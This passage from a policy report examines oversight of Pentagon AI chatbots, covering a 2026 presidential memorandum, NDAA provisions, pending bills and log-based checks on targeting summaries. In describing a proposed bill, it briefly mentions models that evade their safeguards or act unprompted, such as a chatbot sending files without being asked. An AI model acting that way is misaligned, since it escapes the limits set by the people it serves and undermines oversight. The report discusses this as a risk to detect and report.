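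The Pentagon could fairly argue against running these checks from a large central office. A submarine squadron and a hospital use AI for different things, their own experts know what a dangerous mistake looks like, and nine of the ten respondents had at least begun to set up oversight bodies. Hegseth has also said that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect AI. But six of the ten told GAO they would benefit from shared tools and practices, which the division and the council exist to provide. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology rejected the idea of a trade-off, telling Military Times that responsible AI and "operationally effective AI" should be considered the same thing.

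### The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and its accompanying guidance. It orders a revision of Directive 3000.09 and sets a policy with four parts: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance and accountability matter most for overseeing chatbots.

Under assurance, the memorandum requires national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The three teams that didn't know whether anyone would monitor their outputs would have trouble claiming to meet that standard, but they gave that answer almost a year before the memorandum existed. The definition requires only that monitoring be possible,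 so a headquarters that kept complete logs but never opened them might comply.

The assurance duty also bars any company from having "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that US forces depend on. A supplier that runs the servers and the filters has that capability almost by definition, and OpenAI presents its control of both as proof that it can hold the Pentagon to the company's limits. If agencies apply the duty strictly, they will have to remove the supplier's only means of stopping a forbidden use immediately. The Pentagon has good reason to want that power removed, but nobody else outside the government has a comparable one.

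Under accountability, the memorandum bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". All use must respect civil liberties and privacy law, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for this "at every level of command". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy group, calls this language lip service. On surveillance the criticism is largely fair, because the memorandum forbids only what is already illegal or unauthorised and doesn't settle whether agencies may use AI to analyse location data they have bought. Naming the responsible people still has some value, because an inspector general can ask a particular commander what she did to meet the duty. Citizens can't sue over a breach, however, since the memorandum creates no right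 enforceable against the government.

The only sanction is against suppliers. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four parts of the policy. They can do so for default, if the company failed to perform, or for convenience, if the government no longer wants the contract. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year, and must report it in writing within 30 days to the president's science and national security advisers. The memorandum does not require anyone to tell Congress.

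A supplier that kept insisting on its own limits might well fit that description. The Pentagon could then drop it without making a supply-chain finding like the one it had to defend in two courts against Anthropic. It could also act against the company's work as a subcontractor. Crowell & Moring expects the four parts to become contract requirements, so suppliers may soon have to accept them in writing. The memorandum has no matching penalty for an agency that uses a chatbot for unlawful surveillance.

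It does order a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and gave officials until 3 September to issue it. The policy must follow the rules for civilian agencies as closely as is appropriate, and most of those agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses. If the policy included even part of that duty, outsiders would learn much more than they know now. A classified annex was due on the same day, so some of the rules will be secret.

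### What Congress has enacted

Congress passes a defence authorization act every year to set Pentagon policy. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025 and contains several provisions on AI. Lawfare explains those on safety and oversight, and ETO AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, summarises each one separately, for example in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

| Section | What it requires | What it could reveal about chatbots |
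|---|---|---|
| 1061 | More information for Congress on autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis | Little, unless officials treat the chatbot as part of a weapon |
| 1512 | A security policy for AI within 180 days, and a report on threats by 31 August 2026 | Leaks and attacks, but not wrong answers |
| 1533 | A team to assess AI models, and a framework for testing, security and ethical use | Accuracy, if the tests include tasks such as summarising |
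| 1535 | A steering committee on the future of AI, reporting to Congress by 31 January 2027 | Long-term risks more than daily use |
| 6602 | Intelligence agencies must track how well, safely and lawfully their AI works | Errors and unlawful uses in intelligence work |
| 6603 | Testing standards for common uses of AI in intelligence | Weak performance on those uses |

Section 6603 is the provision closest to this report's subject. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* summarises it as applying the intelligence agencies' AI policies to publicly available models in classified environments. A commercial chatbot on a secret network is such a model. Sections 6602 and 6603 bind the intelligence community, however, so they would cover an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency but perhaps not a targeting officer who uses the same model at a combatant command.

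Section 1533 applies more widely, to the whole Pentagon. Its assessment framework is not due until June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. By then staff will have had GenAI.mil for a year and a half. The framework could still bring the voluntary testing advice that the CDAO has published since 2024 closer to being a requirement.

Section 1532 is probably the easiest rule in the act to check. It bars the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, or systems from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The secretary can grant exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. An administrator can quickly search a network for banned software, but that search won't show whether someone is using an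 approved chatbot for the wrong purpose.

### What Congress has not finished

The fiscal 2027 act was still unfinished in early December 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In the Senate, a vote on 14 July to begin debate failed by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the military action against Iran and the bill's overall funding. In November Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the armed services committee, expected the act and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported. If the act isn't finished before the new Congress meets in January, both versions lapse.

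The House version would create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, from development to daily operation. It should collect cases like the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, so that other headquarters can learn to watch for chatbot findings that staff have rewritten as standard intelligence reports. But staff cannot report a model's error until they recognise that the model made it, and in the ship case nobody did until shortly before the boarding. An analyst who expects punishment may also keep quiet.

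The Arms Control Association described a Senate committee provision that would require some military AI systems to record target selection data. Of the pending measures, this one would leave the most evidence for inspectors, though only for the systems it covers. Field (2026) points out in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate version also restricts some officials' travel until they meet objectives set by Congress. The penalty is crude, but an office with 29 unfinished tasks might respond to it sooner than to another recommendation.

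Senators Banks and Gillibrand would instead require suppliers to report on themselves. Their bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies above its $100 million threshold. Vincent reports that the companies would have to describe their security, say who has access to their models, and disclose cases where a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a stolen model and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour. Banks told Vincent that he wanted to stop insider threats, while Gillibrand complained that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails".

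The bill would help the Pentagon most with faults that show up outside its own networks. If a company's public chatbot started sending files without being asked, the Pentagon would know within about a week and could check its own copy. The company could not report the same fault on a classified network unless its cleared staff saw it there and were allowed to describe it.

Democrats will take control of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Elizabeth Warren's July letter about the May agreements was only a request. Her party's committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which recipients must answer or fight in court, and to hear secret evidence behind closed doors. Legal 500 reports that Democrats have promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracting, but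 the chairs will have to divide their time between chatbots, the Iran war, chip exports and data centres.

### Who would notice the unread intercepts?

The officer or legal adviser who reviews the target file is best placed to notice that the analyst never opened the original messages. Both work on the secret network and can question the analyst before anyone fires. But if the file doesn't mark which passages a model wrote, they have little reason to ask, and they may have a dozen other files to clear. The Responsible AI Division would hear about the problem only if the unit reported it.

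The Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) could investigate after a complaint and has access to secret records. The office has already evaluated how the CDAO governs and buys AI, and it closes a recommendation only after verifying that officials have done what they promised. That evaluation covered the CDAO's procedures, not what staff ask their chatbots. The law also lets the secretary stop an inquiry that touches on operational plans or intelligence, although the secretary must then notify Congress. Many of the most important chatbot uses involve one or the other.

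GAO's auditors can also work with secret material, as they did when they picked purchases from the Pentagon's classified list, but their audits are slow. The Responsible AI review ran from September 2024 to October 2026, and in that time the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil and signed eight companies for its classified networks. An audit can show that a headquarters has no system for checking summaries, but it will seldom catch an individual analyst who fails to check them.

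If a family's house were bombed because of a bad chatbot summary, the courts would probably never hear of it. The family would not know that a chatbot had written the summary, and the government could fight to keep the evidence secret. Anthropic, by contrast, could sue because it knew what the Pentagon had done to it. Courts have been more useful in getting documents released. The Intercept, for example, sued and won 400 pages of contract papers, though they were heavily redacted.

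An easier check is possible inside the network. The chatbot's log shows which messages went into a summary, and the system that stores the messages can record which of them the analyst opened. If a summary draws on 40 intercepts and the analyst opened only two before filing it, he broke the rule. A cleared inspector could compare the two logs for a sample of 50 target files each month. This wouldn't prove that analysts had carefully read the messages they opened. It also requires a headquarters that keeps both logs and someone with time to compare them. The Responsible AI Division's three staff couldn't make those comparisons for the whole department.
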